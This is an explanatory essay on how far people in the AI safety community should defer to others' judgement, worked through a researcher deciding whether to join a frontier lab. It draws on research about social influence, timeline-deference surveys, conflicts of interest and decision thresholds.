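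Later research suggests that the effect depends on people's initial guesses. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that nobody can tell whether social influence helps a group without knowing how varied and accurate its initial guesses were. In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), people's estimates improved by similar amounts whether they saw all the shared information or only an average.

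*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few first guesses were wildly high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because a simple average gives those guesses too much weight. Groups did better with equal influence when the first guesses were spread more evenly.

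Guesses about when powerful AI will arrive can also include a few very distant dates. But surveys usually report the median, which those guesses hardly affect, so influential insiders aren't needed to correct the average. The researcher has more reason to worry about false confidence like the students', because her three advisers may have discussed the lab before they each told her 90 per cent.

### Is AI safety too insular?

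Critics of AI safety often complain that people in the field listen mainly to one another. According to Transformer, many AI safety researchers skip academic journals and conferences and publish on their own forums. They have practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in frontier AI. Another researcher said hiring someone he knows takes much less effort than vetting a stranger. But when David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in mainstream venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

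Transformer also describes how research can crowd into a few areas. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, has attracted a surge of newcomers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academics who study how computers process language complained that the newcomers keep reinventing existing methods. Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work in the area. This doesn't prove that people joined the field out of deference, because a promising method would also attract many researchers.

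Some people in the field agree with the critics. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight thought the community was too insular, and four thought its members didn't think for themselves enough. One suspected that many people defer without realising it. But the interviewer also found more disagreement than outsiders might expect.

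| Opinion | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will be much like today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| AI that doesn't share our goals could well take over | 7 | 2 |
| Progress will be extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a bad idea | 3 | 1 |

The rows don't add up to 17, because not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewer chose people partly because their opinions varied, which may exaggerate how divided the field is. On the other hand, everyone took the idea of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part. The interviewer also asked people to avoid deferring, so the answers are closer to independent impressions than to the views people act on.

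These interviews and the wide range of answers in the February 2026 survey suggest that people in AI safety don't all believe the same things, though they could still share the blind spots that worried Cremer.

In Zollman's model, though, a group learns from the options its members try, so varied opinions help only if they lead to varied actions. Daniel Filan, one of the people interviewed, said that people in AI safety mostly play an "inside game" by joining AI companies to influence them, whereas environmentalists mostly protest against oil companies from outside. He found it hard to tell which approach works better. Some people campaign against the labs, but so many safety researchers work at Anthropic that the community gets much more experience of working inside labs than of opposing them from outside.

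### Acting together without agreeing

Some plans work only if most people take part. Suppose ten safety researchers are considering a joint threat to resign unless their lab publishes a safety plan. The threat is a good idea but will work only if at least eight join, and each has a 65 per cent chance of recognising that it is good. If they decide separately, eight or more will join only 26 per cent of the time. If they agree in advance that everyone will join if at least six vote for it, the threat will go ahead 75 per cent of the time. The same rule makes the group more likely to act on a bad idea. If the threat were a bad idea, and each of them had a 65 per cent chance of seeing that, they would go ahead 9 per cent of the time rather than less than 1 per cent.

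The researchers who lose the vote can go along with the threat and still say they think it is wrong. Cotton-Barratt wants more of this kind of deference instead of pressure to share beliefs. He would have an employee tell the boss, "I'm doing X because you told me to", and add that Y looks better. The boss can then explain X or reconsider it. Similarly, workshop organisers can ask everyone to assume for the day that a nuclear war is coming without asking anyone to believe it.

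He concedes that a group might coordinate even better if its members both accepted authority and felt pressure to agree, but guesses that the gain isn't worth the damage to their thinking. He has no data on how much damage the pressure does. The Zurich experiment gives him some support, since the students' guesses converged without any pressure.

When a leader decides what people do but not what they believe, members can keep their own opinions, but the group may still try too few options. If a leader assigns all ten researchers to the same project, they can keep their doubts but won't find out whether another project would have gone better. A leader can also use authority to fix this. Zollman points out that the person who tries an unpopular option bears the burden while the whole group benefits from the results, so too few people will volunteer. A funder can pay someone to do it, if she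 is willing to fund work she thinks will probably fail.

Open authority is also harder to arrange in a loose community than in a company. A grantmaker can tell a grantee to follow a plan and say that criticism is welcome, but the grantee may still fear that criticising the plan will hurt their chances of renewal.

### Dividing the roles

Emrik, a commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay, proposed that people take on different roles in each area of expertise:

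- **Decision-makers** face important choices and should use all the evidence they can get, including other people's opinions.
- **Experts** try to be safe to defer to. They rely on arguments and observations, and are very reluctant to change their minds just because someone else disagrees, even another expert.
- **Explorers** pursue neglected ideas and accept that they will probably be wrong more often.

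This would solve the problem of the 25 people and the funder. If the 25 people act as experts and report what they thought before hearing from the insider, the funder can combine their answers and be right 94 per cent of the time. The 25 people can then follow the majority in their own decisions and be right just as often. They can still share evidence that the others can check, such as an error in a lab's safety report. Explorers, like the stubborn doctor, would produce evidence about options that everyone else has given up on.

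But the division is hard to maintain, because influential people in AI safety often have more than one role. A grantmaker has to consider other people's opinions when she decides what to fund, but newcomers also ask her what she thinks of the labs. She would need to keep her own impression separate from the view she reaches after considering other people's opinions, and say which one she is giving. Stating her own impression might also count against her, since, as Ngo noticed, people who do this tend to look more extreme than people who defer.

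Emrik thought the effective altruism community was already surprisingly healthy, partly because lower-status members mostly defer to higher-status ones, so opinions seldom return to the people they came from. Schubert's impression that professionals at the largest organisations defer more than other members suggests the opposite. Neither had measurements, and nobody seems to have tested whether assigning roles makes a real community more accurate.

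People may mistake explorers for experts. Emrik described himself as an explorer and warned readers that he was "not safe to defer to", but few people with unusual ideas about AI give such a warning.

The researcher can use the scheme without waiting for the rest of the community. She is a decision-maker while she considers the job, but if a student later asks her about the same lab, she becomes one of his experts and should give him her independent impression.

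## How should you decide how far to defer on a question about AI labs?

Suppose the researcher again has two weeks to decide whether to take a safety job at a frontier lab or stay in her present job. She trusts the same three people: the grantmaker, the lab's employee and the head of the small nonprofit. All three tell her to accept, but this time she learns that two of them took their view from the third.

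### A first answer, before asking anyone

She starts by spending an evening thinking through the arguments alone. Her independent impression is still that joining has a 40 per cent chance of doing more good than harm, but now she writes down her reasoning. She thinks the outcome depends mostly on whether the safety team has enough computing power and whether it can publish its results. If both are true, she puts the chance that joining does more good than harm at 70 per cent, and otherwise at 20 per cent. As an outsider, she thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that both are true.

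0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%

This breakdown is more useful to her than the total. If an adviser just says "90 per cent", she can only average his estimate with hers, but if she knows they disagree about the team's computing power, she can ask him what he has seen. She also has to write the breakdown before she hears her advisers' answers, because once three people she respects have said yes, she will read every argument knowing which answer they expect.

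### Dividing the question

Nobody is good at answering every part of the question, so someone deciding whether to take a job at an AI lab can divide it up and ask who, if anyone, has shown skill at each part.

| Part of the question | Who has shown skill at it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Facts inside the company, such as the team's computing power | The lab's employee, who sees them | Defers to him, after some checks |
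| Forecasts of AI progress | People with graded predictions, but none of her advisers | Uses the forecasters' figures |
| Effects on competition between labs | Nobody | Stays unsure |
| Whether it is right to work for such a company | Nobody whose skill she could confirm | Listens to arguments and decides herself |
| Personal fit | People who have managed her | Asks them |

The effect she would have at the company also depends partly on the company's overall effect. Carlsmith thinks a person can do good inside a harmful company, but he points out that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful company should therefore expect to do harm unless their particular work counteracts it.

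The researcher therefore needs to know what the job involves. 80,000 Hours thinks training bigger models on more data probably speeds up transformative AI the most, while fine-tuning finished models does less. It also gives little weight to the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company that picks her probably expects her to do the work better than the next candidate, so she could do more harm than that candidate if the work is harmful.

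She can make the least progress on competition. Carlsmith noted that imagining the AI industry without Anthropic also requires imagining what all of its staff would be doing instead. None of her advisers knows what the staff of the lab that wants to hire her would otherwise be doing, so she remains as uncertain about competition as she was before.

Advice about personal fit has a different weakness. Cotton-Barratt points out that following someone who would make a better decision than you can still lead to a worse decision if you can't tell them enough about your situation. The grantmaker has twenty minutes for a call and doesn't know what her current job is like. Articles are even less reliable here, because their writers know nothing about her.

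### Three voices, one source

Next she asks each adviser how and when they reached their view. The grantmaker says the lab's employee convinced him over dinner in the spring. The head of the nonprofit heard the same view from that employee at a workshop the year before. Neither has looked into the safety team since.

Suppose each of them would tell 90 per cent of people with a good offer to accept, and 60 per cent of people with a bad one. Three independent yeses would raise her probability that the offer is good from 40 per cent to 69 per cent. But two of the three only repeat the employee's, so she should count one yes and move to 50 per cent.

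Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people treat one another's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive as independent, when all of them may come from the same ten people or so. In the comments, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain milestone, citing smart people they trusted. He talked to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen people repeating Hassabis's prediction added no evidence for it, but he turned out to be right about a year later.

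Cotton-Barratt adds that when people defer in a chain, a change of mind at the top takes time to reach the bottom. If the employee has grown doubtful since the workshop, the head of the nonprofit may still be recommending the lab. The researcher should therefore ask the employee what he thinks now.

She also needs to be careful with the reasons he gives. Emrik, who proposed that people act as decision-makers, experts or explorers, warned in another comment that someone who hears technical reasons for a forecast may think they are weighing the reasons when they are using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. The reasons are usually selective too, since the speaker may leave out opposing arguments. Clarke admitted that he had often done this himself.

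So she asks the employee mainly about what he has seen. He tells her how much computing power the team has and shows her its publication rules, and she raises her figure for that part from 40 per cent to 90.

0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20% = 65%

This replaces the 50, because his general yes rests partly on the same facts and keeping both would count him twice. She also reached 65 last time, but by moving halfway toward three people's views. This time she has deferred to one person about one thing, and she knows which fact would prove him wrong.

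### What each adviser stands to lose

Before relying on the 90, she asks what the employee would lose if he told her to stay away. He owns shares in the lab and would like to work with her. The grantmaker and the head of the nonprofit own no shares, but the nonprofit depends on the grantmaker's money and the lab's goodwill. She should ask about these interests directly, because people don't always volunteer them. Karnofsky, for example, left out of a post that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic, and explained that he had expected readers to assume it. He then edited the post to disclose her equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and didn't deny that the conflict of interest might be affecting his views.

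None of this shows that the employee is wrong, though a warning from someone with shares would have been stronger evidence than his praise. She can also ask him about the last person he advised to turn the lab down. If he names two people and explains why, his recommendation is more informative than if he has never advised anyone to turn it down.

### The best-informed critic

She then looks for the best-informed person who thinks she shouldn't join the lab. A friend puts her in touch with a researcher who left the safety team last year. He confirms what the employee said about computing power, but says managers ignored the team's findings when they released the last two models. If he is right, a well-equipped team can still achieve little. She lowers her 70 per cent to 50, which brings the total down to 47.

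A good critic may also suggest an option she hasn't considered. Greg Colbourn, a critic of Carlsmith's statement, wrote that it read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Richard Chappell fairly replied that Carlsmith weighed the objections and responses differently. But Colbourn also complained that Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, working for an international treaty to restrain all the labs, perhaps as a lobbyist or diplomat. Carlsmith had discussed working on restraint from outside, and he kept the details of his own alternatives private. Still, the researcher has so far compared the offer only with her present job, so she should ask the former employee what he would have her do instead.

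Her friends may make it harder to learn from him. In a comment on Clarke's request, Geoffrey Miller described what he called anti-deference, in which people dismiss someone for disagreeing with their community, or even become more confident in their own views because that person disagrees. If the grantmaker laughs when she mentions the former employee, the laugh shows the grantmaker's attitude but gives her no information about the last two releases.

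### Checking a claim without trusting anyone

The employee and the former employee now disagree about something she can look into. Karnofsky's *Minimal-trust investigations* describes how to do this. The investigator stops trusting other people's judgement on one question and digs into it until they can keep up with experts on that narrow subject. He thinks most people have never done this, even in communities that prize critical thinking.

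Karnofsky's main example dates from his early years at GiveWell. The usual case for insecticide-treated bednets is that rigorous trials showed they prevent malaria deaths, and each net costs only a few dollars. Karnofsky read the main review of the trials and many of the studies behind it. Some of the researchers had visited homes every day or every week to check that people were using their nets, which charities don't do. The most recent trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now hand out. People might now use their nets less, and mosquitoes might have become resistant to the insecticide, so the trials couldn't settle whether today's nets work.

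He and his colleagues then gathered data on these points. People told them that malaria fell wherever charities distributed nets, but in at least one case the malaria "data" turned out to be estimates that assumed nets reduce malaria. The usual case for nets still held up fairly well. People seemed to use nets about 60 to 80 per cent of the time, much as they had in the trials, though he remained worried about resistance. He says most such investigations leave him with a lot more doubt.

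To check the former employee's claim, the researcher spends four evenings reading the safety team's papers and what the lab published about its last two models, and comparing the dates. The lab published the team's warning about one model and released it unchanged, but it delayed the other model's release and retrained it. The former employee was half right, so the researcher, who had lowered her estimate from 70 per cent to 50, raises it to 60.

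0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

Karnofsky also recommends looking up what someone really said, which is much quicker. He is often surprised by how badly people misrepresent one another, and by default he no longer trusts claims of the form "person A said X". The head of the nonprofit had told her that a well-known critic of the labs now approves of safety jobs at all of them. She finds the critic's essay in ten minutes, and in it the critic approves of one job at one company.

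These checks also help her judge her advisers. Karnofsky often learns a small part of a subject thoroughly, then looks for people who are thoughtful and responsive about that part, whether or not they agree with him. He trusts those people more on the rest of the subject. If the employee answers her notes on the two releases by correcting a date and admitting that the team lost one argument, she has a reason to trust his other reports about the company. She has less reason to trust him about competition between labs, which he can't see from inside his own.

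The method takes so long that Karnofsky still holds about 99 per cent of his beliefs on trust. A beginner can also misunderstand the part she has studied. For example, the lab may have delayed the second model because it was short of chips, not because of anything the team found. If so, her 60 should go back to 50. She can reduce this risk by sending her notes to both the employee and his critic and asking what she got wrong.

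A few checks can also miss false claims. Suppose an adviser has made 20 factual claims and 4 of them are false. If the person relying on him checks 3 at random, she has only a 51 per cent chance of finding a false one. If she checks 6, the chance is 79 per cent. She should choose which claims to check herself, because the adviser would probably suggest the ones he is surest of.

### How sure does she need to be?

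Whether 56 per cent is enough depends on how much good or harm she might do, compared with what she would do otherwise. She should accept if her probability is higher than this:

required probability = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here, harm is the damage if joining turns out badly, and benefit is the good it does if it turns out well.

| Situation | Harm compared with benefit | Probability she needs |
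|---|---|---|
| Harm and benefit are equal, and she can't undo anything | Equal | 50% |
| If it goes badly, she will leave in time to avoid half the harm | Half | 33% |
| There is an even chance that she will stay anyway | Three-quarters | 43% |
| The job could do three times as much harm as good | Three times | 75% |

Taking a job can be harder to reverse than it seems. 80,000 Hours reports that some people find it hard to give up the pay at these companies, which often rewards them for staying longer, and that they leave later than they think they should (the "golden handcuffs" problem). Employers that value independence, such as governments and outside evaluators, may also be wary of former lab employees, especially those who still own shares. But people do leave for important jobs elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI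 and is now chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. 80,000 Hours chose its examples to show what is possible, so the researcher can't use them to estimate her own chances of doing the same.

She thinks there is an even chance that she would stay too long, so she needs 43 per cent to accept, and she has 56. For a job training larger models, she might need 75 per cent, in which case she should decline.

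How far she should defer also depends on how much time she has. If the lab wanted an answer tomorrow, she could still write down her impression and ask each adviser how they knew, which would leave her at 50 per cent. That would be enough for a job she could leave, but not for one that might do three times as much harm as good. She would lose almost nothing by asking the lab for more time, and with two more months she could visit the team, talk to several people who had left it and rely much less on the employee.

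### Can a blended probability mislead her?

To use the required probability, you have to assume that everyone agrees about how much good and harm is possible, but people who disagree about labs usually disagree about this too. One reader of Trammell's essay on deferring to a community thought this was a reason not to act on blended probabilities at all.

Suppose you think an unusual plan has a 90 per cent chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10 per cent chance of earning $100. The plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on theirs, so if you give both views equal weight, it is worth $455. If you instead average the chances and the payoffs separately, you get a 50 per cent chance of $550, which is worth only $275. According to the reader, people who blend probabilities forget that the chance of success and the value of success often go together. Going against a consensus makes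 you more likely to be wrong, but it also makes success more valuable.

Trammell answered that this problem has nothing to do with deference. If you see the corner of something sticking out of the ground, it might be a treasure chest or a huge boulder, and you are more likely to succeed in digging out a chest. To decide whether to dig, you multiply the chance that it is a chest by the chance of getting a chest out and by the value of the treasure. Both probabilities can take everyone's opinion into account.

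The same method works for the plan. You and the experts started out equally credible, but success was nine times as likely on your view as on theirs. If the plan succeeds, the chance that you were right about it therefore rises from 50 per cent to 90 per cent. That makes the average payoff from a successful plan $910 rather than $550, and half of $910 is $455.

Trammell is right about the arithmetic. The $275 comes from misusing blended probabilities, and someone who avoids the mistake can keep using them. The reader still argued that people should choose between policies without ever forming a single blended belief. The reader also thought that no defender of modesty has given a principled account of when a person may act on their own judgement against that of most people on earth. Trammell thought this depended on a deeper dispute about decision theory and didn't pursue it.

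Even if Trammell is right, people who exchange single percentages can easily make the $275 mistake, which can also make a plan involving a lab look too good. Suppose the researcher's offer was for a job training larger models. Supporters and critics of the lab agree that success would be worth 10 units of good. Supporters put the chance of success at 80 per cent and the harm from failure at 2 units, while critics put them at 20 per cent and 14 units.

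| | Chance of success | Harm if it fails | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 80% | 2 | +7.6 |
| Critics | 20% | 14 | −9.2 |
| Chances and harms averaged separately | 50% | 8 | +1.0 |
| Average of the two expected values | | | −0.8 |

She would accept if she averaged the chances and harms separately, and decline if she averaged the expected values. So she should ask a critic both how likely failure is and how bad it would be. The former employee thinks that if the safety job goes badly, she will mostly have wasted two years. This is close enough to her own estimate of the harm that she can keep the 43 per cent.

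### Events that would change her mind

She decides to accept. Before she starts, she writes down what would make her leave, because her colleagues will influence her as soon as she arrives. When Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race, Michael Dickens asked him what conditions would make that a good idea. The researcher should answer the same kind of question about her own job while she is still outside the company:

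- The team doesn't have the promised computing power within six months.
- The lab releases a model despite the team's written objection and gives the team no reason.
- The lab weakens a safety commitment without announcing the change.
- She finds a better job for reducing the risk. Carlsmith thought this was the most likely reason he would leave Anthropic.

To test her decision, she needs an event that is much more likely if joining was a mistake than if it wasn't. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the lab will ignore a written objection within a year if joining was a mistake, and a 15 per cent chance if it wasn't. If the lab does ignore one, her confidence that joining was right should fall from 56 per cent to 24, and she should leave. If the year passes without this happening, her confidence should rise to 73 per cent, because the absence of an event that would have counted against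 the lab has to count in its favour.

She gives the list to a friend who works outside the labs and asks him to go through it with her in six months. She can also ask her advisers what would change their minds. An adviser who can't think of anything probably isn't watching the lab very closely. 80,000 Hours published its advice on working at frontier labs in June 2023, and in May 2024 it decided to rewrite that advice because events since then had made it more concerned.

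### Saying whom she followed

Her decision is now evidence for other people, who may count her as a fourth person in favour of the lab unless she says where her view came from.

Clarke asked people who give a date for powerful AI to say whom they defer to and how. One wording he suggested was "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to." He also wanted people who ask for a date to ask how the other person arrived at it.

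Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported a survey of 91 forum users, who named the people they deferred to most on the subject. The most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Clarke grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who had heard timelines from followers of all three could easily have counted them as three separate opinions.

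The survey has limits. Its respondents were volunteers, and one commenter thought it showed only whom people claim to defer to, since many would rather say they think for themselves. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular names were deferring to the popular ones.

When a student asks the researcher about the lab, she can give him two estimates of the chance that joining does good. Her estimate is 36 per cent if she uses only what she has checked herself. For that figure, she returns to her original 40 per cent on the team's computing power and publication rules but keeps the 60 per cent she reached by reading about the releases. Her estimate rises to 56 per cent if she also counts the employee's word. If the student has already talked to the employee, he should start from the 36 per cent.

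### When less work will do

This took her about 25 hours, and she couldn't do the same for every open letter or donation. Cotton-Barratt thinks deferring makes sense when a good answer matters a lot compared with the effort of finding out whom to follow, particularly on subjects a person doesn't hope to master. She may spend her career on AI safety, so she gains more from working through this question herself than a donor with $50 to give would.

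| Signs that favour deferring | Signs against |
|---|---|
| People have checked the adviser's past answers to similar questions | Nobody could tell if the adviser were wrong |
| The adviser has seen the facts and can say which ones matter | The adviser heard it from someone you have already counted |
| The answer costs the adviser something | The adviser gains if you agree |
| The adviser has heard your best objection and can answer it | The objection is new to the adviser |
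| You can undo a mistake cheaply | A mistake would be large or permanent |
| You need an answer soon and won't study the subject | You have time and will work on the subject for years |

These signs often conflict. The lab's employee had seen the facts but owned shares, so the researcher believed him about the computing power and made up her own mind about the company. She couldn't have decided how far to defer by counting the signs on each side, because one sign can outweigh the rest.
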